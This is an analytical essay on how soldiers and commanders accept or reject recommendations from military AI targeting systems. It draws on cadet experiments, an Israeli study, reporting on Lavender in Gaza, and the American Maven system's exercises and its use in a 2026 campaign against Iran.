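| Stranger leaves cabin | Camera | 29% | 14% |
| Stranger walks past | Gun | 96% | 98% |
| Stranger walks past | Phone | 94% | 87% |

The cadets therefore shot roughly seven in ten of the people who came out of the cabin with a camera, and more than eight in ten when the picture was less clear. Perhaps a person raising a camera looked too much like someone taking aim. The cadets judged these clips poorly on their own, so correct labels could have helped them a lot. In the other scene they were nearly always right, so correct labels could hardly have improved their decisions, although wrong labels could still have made them worse.

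### What the missing effect can tell us

The 81 cadets made 972 decisions, which the researchers split among four analyses. For the higher-resolution clips of a person with a camera, the published margins of error allow for correct labels making cadets anywhere from about 12 percentage points less accurate than wrong labels to nearly 18 points more accurate. An 18-point improvement would spare almost one in five of those people. The experiment makes it unlikely that cadets simply followed the labels, but it can't rule out an influence large enough to matter in war.

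The instructions may also have weakened any effect, because the researchers warned the cadets that labels could be wrong. Dobos and colleagues think this may have led some cadets to ignore the labels. The West Point results make this plausible, since cadets there switched about half as often when the adviser was still in testing. But all the Australian cadets got the warning, so the experiment can't show what they would have done without it.

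Ignoring the labels was also reasonable. If correct and incorrect labels were equally common, as the design suggests, the labels distinguished cameras from rifles no more accurately than chance. A cadet who noticed one obvious mistake had good reason to disregard the next label. Real vision software would have to be much more accurate to be worth fielding, and soldiers might come to rely on it after seeing it identify objects correctly.

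A label is also different from a recommendation to shoot or hold fire. A cadet could believe that a stranger had a rifle but see no hostile intent, or believe that the object was a camera and shoot because the stranger seemed to be spotting for the enemy. Unlike the West Point cadets, the Australian cadets did not record a decision before seeing the labels, so the researchers could not see who had changed their minds. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, the researchers gave the cadets an open-ended questionnaire immediately afterwards. The article does not report the answers, which might show whether cadets had noticed the labels and disbelieved them or had been too busy watching the stranger to read them.

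### From cadets to commanders

Both experiments tested tasks that junior personnel do. Horowitz and Kahn chose aircraft identification partly because they thought the public would do it much as low-ranking soldiers would. A commander more often receives a plan or target that several other people have already worked on. The West Point cadets will become second lieutenants, and any who reach senior command will do so decades from now. Age and experience may change how they treat software, since cadets in Lushenko's surveys trusted AI more than war college officers did. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating their experiment with sergeants, other services and officers later in their careers.

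The cadets could also check the advice by looking at a picture. Someone approving a target that software has picked out from intercepted calls and months of location data often can't check it in the time available. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, where they had less time or could see less. The 8% error rate comes from rounds in which cadets could verify the answer, so it is probably too low for commanders who have to take more on trust.

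Commanders would also use the same system for months, whereas the West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes. The cadets got feedback on their answers only in the practice rounds, which had no adviser, so they had little chance to become complacent about a good system or learn to distrust a bad one. This weakness is common. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes with continued use.

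Kahn and colleagues point out that standard procedures might also require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. A soldier who then followed wrong advice would be obeying a rule, so an experiment on individual judgment would not detect the problem. They suggest testing teams instead.

Finally, the cadets did not face an inquiry if they shot a photographer or misidentified an aircraft. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* argues that commanders who trust their own judgment and turn out to be wrong may look negligent, while those who followed the AI can say they used the most advanced tool available. Neither experiment varied the number of civilians at risk. In a study of 2,015 Israeli military personnel, participants were especially averse to a targeting system's advice when expected collateral damage was high, according to an abstract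 quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

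## Israeli targeting systems: an experiment and the reports from Gaza

In the Israeli study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026) by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, participants were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence behind it came from AI than when it came from people. By contrast, Israeli intelligence officers told journalists that during the war in Gaza the army adopted lists of people to kill from a system called Lavender, and one officer spent about 20 seconds on each name.

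### A replica of a targeting system

The University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, gives reasons to expect either result. Decision-makers might defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or they might prefer human analysts because AI has limits and it may be unclear who is accountable for its errors.

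Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky rebuilt the interface and functions of a real decision-support system used in targeting, then ran two experiments in which a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel judged simulated strikes. Some of the target intelligence came from the AI system and some from human analysts. The researchers also varied the expected collateral damage to test whether the source mattered more when more civilians were at risk.

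Shereshevsky reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI, especially when expected collateral damage was high. Kahn and colleagues had earlier found that West Point cadets, whose task involved no civilians, were about as likely to change their minds in response to an AI as to a human analyst.

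The Israeli comparison shows that the source mattered, but it doesn't show which source led to better decisions. The invented figures below show how many people out of 100 might approve each of two strikes.

| | Approve on an analyst's advice | Approve on the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|
| A strike they ought to approve | 80 | 65 |
| A strike they ought to reject | 50 | 35 |

The gap is 15 people in both rows. Those 15 refusals are algorithm aversion when the strike is good and prevent 15 mistakes when it is bad, though 35 people still follow the AI's wrong advice. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, which is fair if he means that participants did not defer to AI more than to people. Measuring how often participants followed bad AI advice would require strikes with a known right answer. Many realistic strikes don't have one, because the law leaves broad discretion over how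 much civilian harm is excessive.

According to a reader's summary of the paper posted on Schneier on Security, participants who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes, as did men and political conservatives. But a vengeful officer might approve more strikes whether AI or analysts recommended them, so these traits do not by themselves explain the gap between the two.

### Showing the evidence behind a target

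Explanation features are parts of an interface that show the data or reasons behind a recommendation. The same reader noted that the strike scenarios in the second experiment included three points of source data. Shereshevsky writes that more detailed information eliminated the gap between AI and human analysts. In the paper's abstract, the researchers make the slightly weaker claim that explanation features reduced aversion and made people evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

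One possible reason is that participants had been using the source to judge a recommendation's quality. Someone who sees only the recommendation has little else to judge it by, and a commander can at least question a human analyst. When the evidence is on the screen, it matters less who or what compiled it.

If every scenario in the second experiment included the extra source data, the researchers must have inferred its effect by comparing the two experiments. Differences between the two groups of participants could then explain part of the change. A stronger test would give the data to a random half of the participants in a single experiment.

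The Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) calls on armed forces to give explainability higher priority. The Israeli results suggest that explanations can change decisions, but the smaller gap does not show that participants' trust was well calibrated. An explanation that cites three pieces of evidence, such as an intercepted call, a phone location and a photograph, could make a mistaken identification look convincing. To show that explanations help, researchers would have to mix sound targets with mistaken ones and check whether explanations led participants to reject more of the mistaken ones.

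Another reader on Schneier's site pointed out that an analyst who sees some of the inputs can't tell whether the system has withheld others. If the software displays only the three facts that raised a person's score, an officer may never learn about a fourth that would have cleared them.

### What officers said about Lavender and the Gospel

The Israeli military reportedly uses at least two systems that recommend targets. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), the Gospel locates and evaluates structures such as buildings, bridges and tunnels, while Lavender recommends people as targets. The Lieber Institute reports that Israeli officials credited the Gospel with raising the number of targetable sites in Gaza above the previous 50 a year. Public knowledge of Lavender comes mainly from journalists who interviewed Israeli intelligence personnel.

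The original report is by the journalist Yuval Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six intelligence officers who had served in the war and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets spoke to Abraham. Combined with a summary of the same investigation in Fortune (2024), their account runs as follows:

1. The military trained Lavender to recognise the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The data included photographs, mobile-phone information, communication patterns and social media connections.
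2. Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many of these characteristics they matched.
3. People with high scores became potential targets. At one point the list contained as many as 37,000 people.
4. An officer checked a name on the list. One officer said this normally took about 20 seconds, just long enough to make sure that the target was male.
5. Other software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", tracked the targets and showed when they had entered their family homes, which the army then bombed.

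The training data also included some civil defence workers, so Lavender may have learned to flag people who behave like rescuers.

The officers said that early in the war the army gave sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring anyone to check thoroughly why the machine had picked a person or to examine the raw intelligence. The officers also knew that about 10% of Lavender's choices were errors, including people with only a loose connection to a militant group or none. Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine ‘Lavender’ To Target Hamas* quotes testimony from one user, who reported handling dozens of targets a day and having "zero added-value as a human".

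The 20-second figure describes one officer's usual practice, and the 37,000 figure counts people Lavender had marked, not people the army had approved for attack or killed. Abraham's sources say officers often accepted Lavender's recommendations, but they do not say how many names officers approved or rejected.

If 10% of the 37,000 people Lavender marked were errors, it had wrongly marked about 3,700. Checking that a target was male would catch only the women among them. Suppose women made up a fifth of the errors and none of the people marked correctly. The check would then remove 740 names and leave 2,960 wrongly marked men on a list of 36,260, so the error rate would fall only from 10% to about 8%.

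A longer check may have been practical. Spending half an hour on each of the 37,000 names would have taken 18,500 hours, or about a month for sixty analysts working ten hours a day. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) argues that with enough analysts to examine every recommendation, the systems might have been a useful starting point, like a specialised search engine. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence institute, concludes that the evidence points to a focus on speed over accuracy.

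### What the Israeli military denies

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) dispute this account. In a Guardian report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the IDF denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict who might be one, and described its information systems as "merely tools for analysts". An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* says only a military commander can make the final decision to use force, although it lists automation bias among the challenges of using AI.

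The argument resumed in September 2026, when Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. They describe interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, mostly intelligence officers (Abraham and Szor, 2026). In hundreds of cases, one officer knew that families were going about their normal lives and then gave the clearance to bomb them.

In response to the film, the IDF denied letting AI select targets or approving strikes that risked 500 civilian deaths, as Ben Kimon (2026) reports in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*. It also told The Jerusalem Post that highly trained people make its targeting decisions. The IDF said the film relied on anonymous, uncorroborated testimony from junior intelligence personnel, according to i24NEWS's *'The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts'* (2026).

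A military official also told i24NEWS that targeting has seven stages and that all the interviewees had served in the first, without access to the later ones. The Guardian, which produced the film, replied that the interviewees included people involved in operations and final authorisation. Its reply appears in an article critical of the film, *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* (Zlochin, 2026). Outsiders can't determine which account is right without the interviewees' names and posts.

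If the military official is right, an officer who spent 20 seconds on a name was only passing it to the next stage. Zlochin says strike planners, operational commanders and air force personnel then decided whether and how to attack. Zlochin also says the military deployed about 100 lawyers to review proposed strikes within hours of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. According to a RUSI commentary, lawyers must approve every target, whether a person or AI proposed it, even when there are hundreds in a day.

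The number of lawyers is compatible with careful review. The army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day. If 100 lawyers each worked ten hours a day and each target needed one lawyer, they could have spent more than two hours on each target. However, they may have had other work, and the average would not show whether some reviews were rushed.

But a lawyer may examine a strike carefully without asking whether the target is really a militant. The later stages that Zlochin describes cover the choice of weapon, the timing and precautions for civilians. Suppose that 10% of the names entering the second stage are wrong. If six later stages each caught 30% of the remaining mistakes, the mistakes left at the end would amount to about 1% of the original names. If everyone after the first stage treated the target's identity as settled, none of the mistakes would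 be caught.

Other reporting makes that second possibility more worrying. According to an NZ Herald article, reports for senior leaders did not show how the military had derived its intelligence. Several officers in the intelligence division had long worried that faster, machine-assisted decisions concealed flaws. A commander who did not know that a name came from Lavender would have had no special reason to ask about Lavender's errors.

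Opinio Juris calls the two sides' accounts at least partly compatible. A human could have approved every strike, as the IDF insists, even if nobody looked closely at why the software had selected the person. The important dispute is whether anyone checked the basis for the software's selections after the first stage.

### Confidence thresholds and limits on civilian deaths

Some decisions about whom to attack depend on a probability threshold. In The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025), Daniels, a former British army officer with Israeli military and intelligence connections, said that Israeli target officers were apparently content with a probability of about 80%. Daniels said the threshold might be 95% for a low-value target but only 60% for a high-value one.

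These thresholds imply a judgement about how bad it is to attack the wrong person. Leaving aside bystanders, a strike is worthwhile on this reasoning if:

chance of being right × value of a correct strike > chance of being wrong × harm of a mistaken strike

At a threshold of 80%, the expected harm of a strike equals its expected good if a mistaken strike does four times as much harm as a correct strike does good. The table gives the same calculation for the other thresholds.

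| Threshold | Mistaken strikes per 100 at the threshold | Harm of one mistake, in correct strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (low-value target) | 5 | 19 |
| 80% (general) | 20 | 4 |
| 60% (high-value target) | 40 | 1.5 |

The calculation works only if the scores are calibrated, so that 80 out of 100 people with a score of 80 are militants. Lavender's score may only measure how closely a person resembles known militants. Daniels's figures also fit poorly with Abraham's. If the scores were calibrated, a threshold of 95% would produce errors in no more than 5% of cases, about half the rate that the intelligence officers gave for a list that included many low-ranking suspects. The threshold may have changed during the war, the scores may have been badly calibrated, or Daniels may have been describing another system.

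If superiors set the threshold, they make much of the decision to accept the software's recommendations. An officer who approves every name above an 80% threshold may have no view about whether the software is right.

Superiors also reportedly set limits in advance on how many civilians a strike could kill. According to the film's website (NAZA Documentary, 2026), Abraham's 2024 investigation found that the army permitted 15 to 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a low-ranking suspect, and over 100 when the target was a senior commander. The IDF denied approving strikes that risked 500 civilian deaths, but this leaves open whether it used these lower limits.

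Low thresholds do much more harm when strikes also kill bystanders. Of ten strikes on high-value targets, each with a 60% chance of having the right person and 100 expected civilian deaths, about four would hit the wrong person. Those four would kill about 400 civilians for no military gain, and the six that hit the right person would kill about 600 more.

The RUSI commentary on lawyers argues that most of the civilian harm from Israeli air strikes was intentional and accounted for, because the military had extensive surveillance and could choose how much destruction each weapon caused. If so, many civilians died because officers accepted the expected deaths, and better identification of militants would not have saved them. Zlochin cites Sarit Zehavi, a reserve officer who helped develop the IDF's process for estimating civilian harm. Zehavi says the process was meant to reduce casualties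 by changing weapons, warning people to leave or cancelling strikes.

### Why the experiment and the war may differ

The experiment compares acceptance of AI with acceptance of human analysts, while the officers who spoke to Abraham mostly describe how they treated AI. If they would also have approved an analyst's list in 20 seconds, their haste was not specific to AI. They may also differ from officers who did not speak to journalists, some of whom may have rejected many of Lavender's names.

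Still, the testimony suggests several reasons why people who were wary of AI in an experiment might approve its targets in war. The most direct is that, according to Abraham's sources, the army had already approved the use of the lists and did not require officers to examine the evidence. Participants in the experiment had to decide whether a recommendation was good enough, but an officer with doubts about the software could have approved a name because it met the army's standard.

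Testimony supports this explanation, but no experiment has tested it. Researchers could do so by telling half of the participants that a senior commander had already authorised everyone on the list. If the gap between AI and analysts disappeared, orders could explain much of the difference between the experiment and the war.

Limits on civilian deaths could work the same way. In the experiment, high expected collateral damage made participants especially wary of AI. An officer in Gaza allowed to kill up to 20 civilians could treat 15 expected deaths as within the limit, even if that number would have raised doubts in an experiment. The evidence for this comes mainly from the disputed reports about those limits.

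Some commanders may not have known they were accepting advice from AI because, according to the NZ Herald, reports for senior leaders did not show its source. This could explain acceptance higher up the chain of command, but not among the officers who worked directly with Lavender.

The Guardian's sources also described pressure to produce targets. In earlier wars, they said, officers discussed whether to mark a person as a target and a legal adviser then signed off the decision, but after 7 October commanders demanded a continuous supply of targets. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza*, retells the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, said the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000. Halevi answered that the army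 did not have that many approved targets. Netanyahu reportedly replied, "I don't care about targets," and told Halevi to bring down buildings.

Such demands would make every target harder to refuse, because someone would have to find a replacement. They don't prove that individual officers had numerical quotas. The army also changed its rules and the pace of its attacks around the time it began to rely on Lavender, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed.

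Grief may have affected how officers compared machines with people. One officer who used Lavender told the journalists that everyone there had lost people on 7 October, and that this officer had more faith in a "statistical mechanism" than in a grieving soldier. "The machine did it coldly," the officer said. "And that made it easier." The officer was comparing AI with a bereaved colleague, while participants in the experiment compared it with an ordinary analyst. A single interview can't show how common this view was, but it suggests that aversion to AI could fall when people lose confidence in human judgement.

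Even a conscientious officer who reviews dozens of targets a day may also stop looking for mistakes, especially if nine out of ten names seem right. Checking 60 names takes 20 minutes at 20 seconds each, but five hours if the officer spends five minutes reading the evidence for each one. Civilian research on automation makes growing complacency plausible, but nobody has published records showing whether Israeli officers checked less carefully over time.

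The explanation with the least evidence is that participants in the experiment gave cautious answers to look responsible. It may be true, since approving a simulated strike did not benefit them and rejecting one did not let an enemy escape. But wanting to look responsible would also make them cautious about strikes recommended by human analysts, so it would explain the gap only if they thought approving an AI's target looked worse.

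Explanation features would help with only some of these problems. An officer with 20 seconds could spend less than seven seconds on each of three pieces of source data, and would have little reason to read them if the army had already approved the list. An officer who took longer could still be bound by the threshold and the civilian limit. To get better decisions from these features, an army would also have to give officers time to use them and authority to reject a target.

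### When software finds more lawful targets

Shereshevsky considers the supply of targets a deeper problem than automation bias. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem argue that decision-support systems can weaken restraint even if every target is lawful and every commander acts in good faith.

The laws of war permit combatants to attack enemy forces and military objects but do not require them to attack every one. Armies often hold back for moral or practical reasons, or because they can't find and strike everything the law allows. Software makes finding targets much easier. To illustrate, Shereshevsky compares a human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that finds 50 a day.

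Fifty targets a day is 18,250 a year. Suppose commanders approve 90% of the 100 targets people find each year but, because they distrust software, only 30% of the targets it finds. They would approve 90 strikes a year under the old process and 5,475 under the new one, about 60 times as many. If each strike killed one civilian, civilian deaths would rise by the same factor, even though commanders were far less willing to accept each recommendation.

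Ben Daniel makes a related argument about Gaza, but alleges that Israeli leaders intended mass killing and that AI gave them the means. On this view, officers could justify each strike separately while the total became enormous. The 15,000 targets attacked in the first 35 days were more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014, so the daily rate was at least roughly three times as high. By February 2026, after more than two years of war, Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths. No published figures show how many of the dead were killed in strikes that software had recommended.

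Shereshevsky says that the restraint argument rests on theory, not data. The size of the effect in practice depends on what had been limiting the attacks. An air force with plenty of aircraft and bombs but few known targets could do far more damage with such software. One short of bombs might use the longer target list to choose better targets, with little change in its number of strikes.

Shereshevsky and Shany suggest stricter rules for strikes that rely on decision-support systems. The law could presume that such a strike is illegal if expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or allow such strikes only against high-value targets. States would have to agree on which targets are high-value and avoid rewarding an enemy for placing more fighters among civilians. Commanders would also need to know which targets came from software to tell when the stricter rules applied.

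It is also uncertain whether an army without the software would have caused much less destruction. Shereshevsky leaves the question open for urban wars between bitter enemies. If the account of the cabinet meeting is accurate, Halevi still treated the shortage of approved targets as a limit on the bombing, and Netanyahu was prepared to ignore it.

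## Fielded command software: Maven in American service, Delta and GIS Arta in Ukraine

American forces attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, with help from the Maven Smart System. Like the Israeli systems, Maven finds possible targets, but it also proposes a weapon for each one and passes the request to whoever must approve it. Officials have said a lot about its speed but have published much less about how often it is wrong, and almost nothing about how often officers reject its proposals.

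### From a yellow box to a strike order

Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to have software watch the drone video that analysts had no time for. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from a Washington research institute, describes the command platform that grew out of it, which the data company Palantir builds. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, explains how the Army fitted that platform into its chain of command. In outline, a strike proceeds like this:

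1. Maven collects data from many sensors and puts them on one map. The version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024.
2. Computer-vision models search the images for objects such as vehicles and draw a yellow box around each possible target.
3. An analyst looks at the label and confirms or rejects it.
4. The staff locate the target, decide whether it is lawful to attack and give it a priority.
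5. An algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel.
6. The request goes up the chain of command. If the commander approves it, a unit fires, and the staff watch the result through drones or other sensors.

In public demonstrations, a single user can pick the target, choose the aircraft and order the strike from one screen, but the demonstrations don't show who has the authority to do so. According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), American targeting doctrine requires positive identification, a collateral damage estimate weighed against military necessity, and a legal review before a commander approves a strike.

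Several people therefore accept or reject different things before a weapon is fired. The analyst judges whether the object in the yellow box is a missile launcher. The request that reaches the commander already includes the launcher's location and priority, a lawyer's opinion, and an aircraft with enough fuel. A commander who rejects that aircraft and asks for another has overridden Maven's ranking, but has not rechecked whether the object is a launcher.

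Maven's newer features are harder to check. Palantir has added large language models, which let analysts ask questions in ordinary English. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, said the models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intent, develop courses of action and find patterns across thousands of detections. Analysts can't check an interpretation of an Iranian commander's intent by looking at a picture, as they can with a yellow box.

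### Twenty people and two thousand

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven's targeting functions in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. It began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise in the basement of the corps headquarters, and the Department of Defense now holds it three times a year. Soldiers practise finding, choosing and striking targets, first in simulations and eventually with live rounds.

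The best-known result is about staffing. Probasco reports that the corps used about 20 people to match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. Many people consider that cell the most efficient in American history.

Probasco does not say which measure of performance the two cells matched on. If it was the number of targets handled in a day, the comparison does not show whether the targets were right. The 2003 cell was also working in a war, against people who hid and shot back, while the corps was firing at practice targets. The count of 20 people may also leave out some of the help they had. At least 21 companies took part in developing Maven, and some of their engineers sat beside the soldiers during exercises, teaching them the system and noting what frustrated them.

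The saving is probably still real. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that people used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Software that did all the gathering could let the same staff do over 30 times as much analysis, or let about 60 people do the work of 2,000. Cukor's figure therefore explains only part of the reduction to a cell of 20.

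Other accounts of Maven and related AI tools give times instead of staff numbers. They include the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, which describes a part of Maven that searches wide areas for targets, and The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by an Air Force officer.

| Source | What became faster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
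| Field Artillery Association | Identifying, developing and attacking a target | Days | Minutes |
| Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance | Passing targeting data | 12 hours (in 2020) | Under a minute |
| The Washington Institute, citing the head of Central Command | Unspecified processes | Hours or days | Seconds |
| The Washington Institute, citing the head of Air Force special operations | Sending threat intelligence to a cockpit | 20–30 minutes | 2–3 seconds |

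The second and fourth rows are about moving information. A headquarters that receives target data in a minute instead of 12 hours could spend an extra hour on the decision and still finish far sooner. Faster delivery can therefore give commanders more time to question a recommendation, if their superiors let them use the time that way.

Probasco writes that Army leaders hoped Maven would help firing units make 1,000 high-quality decisions in an hour, where a decision could mean choosing a target or dismissing it. If one cell of 20 people had to do this, it would have 20 person-hours for 1,000 decisions, or 72 seconds of one person's time for each. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander each had to look at every target, they would have 24 seconds apiece, close to the 20 seconds that one Israeli officer described spending on a name from Lavender. Spreading the work over many cells would give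 each person longer, but Probasco does not say how many units the Army had in mind.

### Soldiers who switched it off

Scarlet Dragon also produced the best evidence that soldiers reject Maven's output when they should. Many doubted at first that AI would be useful to artillery, and one told Probasco's team that it didn't work, but experience changed their minds. Later, when operators noticed that an algorithm had become less accurate, they disabled it. In another case, soldiers saw that a change in the weather had made an algorithm perform worse, and they worked with the developers to improve it.

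This is close to calibrated trust. It was possible because the soldiers could see the software's mistakes in the images, and because the developers wanted complaints and delivered a new version every 90 days. But Probasco does not say how many of these episodes there were, and soldiers can switch off a faulty algorithm only if they notice its errors.

Kane and Chaudhry report that, as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time in the corps's evaluations, compared with 84% for human analysts. The public figures don't show which objects were involved or how hard the images were to interpret.

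To see why the analyst's check matters, suppose that 600 of 1,000 labels are right and 400 are wrong, and that the analyst judges both kinds with the same accuracy.

| Analyst's accuracy | Right labels confirmed | Wrong labels confirmed | Wrong share of confirmed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 600 | 400 | 40% |
| 84% | 504 | 64 | 11% |
| 70%, because of haste | 420 | 120 | 22% |

A careful check removes most of the wrong labels but also rejects 96 right ones. If haste lowers the analyst's accuracy to 70%, nearly twice as many wrong labels get through. The staff would probably report the hasty check as an improvement because it takes less time. Automation bias could make the results worse than those in the table.

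Both accuracy figures are two years old, and computer vision has improved since then, so Maven may now be better than the analysts. Kane and Chaudhry complain that nobody outside the programme can tell, because the Pentagon has no independent way to measure whether the gap has closed. CSIS is more confident and writes that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no error rates to support this.

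### Later exercises in Europe

The Army's V Corps used Maven in an exercise called Warfighter 26-03 in early 2026. *The Brain of the Battlefield* (Blanco, 2026), an Army press article, quotes V Corps staff on the benefits, including Sergeant Major David Huntington, who said that AI had sped up decisions and improved them. The article includes no timings, error rates or comparison with a staff working without Maven.

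Major Jeffrey Wilson, the corps's operations research officer, was more guarded. He said these systems need defined inputs, instructions and data that reflect how a unit operates, and that otherwise they may produce output that is "inconsistent or not actionable". A brigade that has not set up a tool properly could therefore have good reason to ignore it, even if a neighbouring brigade that has set it up properly relies on it. Anyone counting rejections across the corps would need to know which units had set up their tools properly.

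NATO has also bought Maven, but its Joint Warfare Centre in Norway uses it to build exercises. The centre's *Joint Warfare Centre Advances AI in NATO Training and Exercises* (2026) describes, for example, how staff use Maven to automate the scripts of events that commanders will face. Planners see a working example of a new tool within days and comment on it. That should make the tools more useful, but it doesn't test whether a commander would act on Maven's advice. The centre is well placed to run such a test, because the people who write an exercise know where the enemy really is, and so which recommendations are wrong.

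### What the inspectors examined

In February 2026, the inspectors general of the Pentagon and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces Maven's computer-vision models, issued a joint evaluation. It is classified, and the Pentagon's inspector general has released no redacted version, but the NGA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) includes an unclassified summary.

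According to the summary, the NGA had made significant progress in bringing Maven into its own work and fielding it to the rest of the military, in line with department policy. The inspectors also found that the agency had no formal process for prioritising and standardising Maven's current and future AI capabilities. They recommended a written process with milestones, a plan for sustaining the software and a way to handle users' requests.

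These findings concern management. The inspectors assessed how effectively the agency had integrated and fielded Maven, and the summary has no figures on how accurate Maven's detections were or how analysts handled wrong ones. The classified version may contain some. In June 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general announced a *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations*, which also concerns management and will check whether officials have carried out the Maven recommendation and those from four other reports.

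The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is responsible for testing weapons under realistic conditions. The contents pages of its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) list no Maven entry among the department-wide or Army programmes, though they do list the Command Post Computing Environment, an older Army system whose tasks Maven now automates. Timing may explain the omission, since the report covers the year to September 2025, before the Pentagon decided to make the Maven Smart System a formal programme.

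But the office now has less capacity. Kane and Chaudhry report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff roughly in half in May 2025, and that it has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. In the introduction to the annual report, the office's acting head promised to keep studying, often through surveys, how usable military systems are and how much workload, fatigue and frustration they cause. Surveys could show whether officers like working with Maven, but not whether they rely on it wisely. To test that, Kane and Chaudhry propose experiments that measure how closely operators scrutinise a system when working at the speed of a real operation.

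### A vehicle in Barisha

American commanders were acting on Maven's output years before the war with Iran. In October 2019, special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes an attack nearby, drawing on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. While most American surveillance was focused on the compound, Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

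Barakat, who survived but lost an arm, said the three men inside were on their way home from work at an olive press. His two friends died. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

Maven seems to have correctly detected a vehicle. According to Barakat, the mistake was inferring that the people in it were a threat, and Shabibi does not suggest that the software made that inference. The detection still changed what the commander did, because the vehicle would not have been attacked if nobody had seen it. An accuracy test like the one the 18th Airborne Corps ran would have counted the detection as a success.

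The number of strikes that involved Maven in those years remains classified. Shabibi also examined Somalia, where the software arrived in December 2017, and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians.

### A thousand targets in a day

The figure of 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran comes from press reports. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) attributes it to The Washington Post. Sources disagree on how much Maven contributed. CSIS writes that Maven helped American forces strike the targets, while Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Maven, with Anthropic's model Claude, to generate and prioritise them. By CSIS's account, Maven may only have organised strikes on targets that analysts had known about for years.

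The size of the increase is also unclear. CSIS calls it ten times what was possible before Maven. Kane and Chaudhry describe the pace as more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If it was only a little more than double, American forces were already striking over 400 targets a day without Maven, and a tenfold increase is impossible. CSIS may have meant the number of targets a staff of a given size could process.

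Officers could have spent weeks reviewing the first day's 1,000 targets, because the United States chose when this war would begin. Different people can also review targets at the same time. The first day's average of one target every 86 seconds therefore isn't the time commanders had to review each one. Later targets are more likely to have had hurried reviews, even though there were fewer each day, about 324 (roughly 12,000 over the next 37 days).

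Public statements give little idea of what those reviews were like. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that AI tools let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told Newsweek that operators have very little time to confirm that a target is legitimate, and that mistakes will follow. Neither man said how many minutes reviews took or what share of targets were refused (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). At a hearing in September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

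Kane and Chaudhry go further and write that no one inside or outside the programme can say how many of Maven's identifications during the campaign were correct. They can't know what classified records contain, but the Pentagon has published nothing that contradicts them. It has also not published its inquiry into the bombing of a school in Minab on the first day of the campaign.

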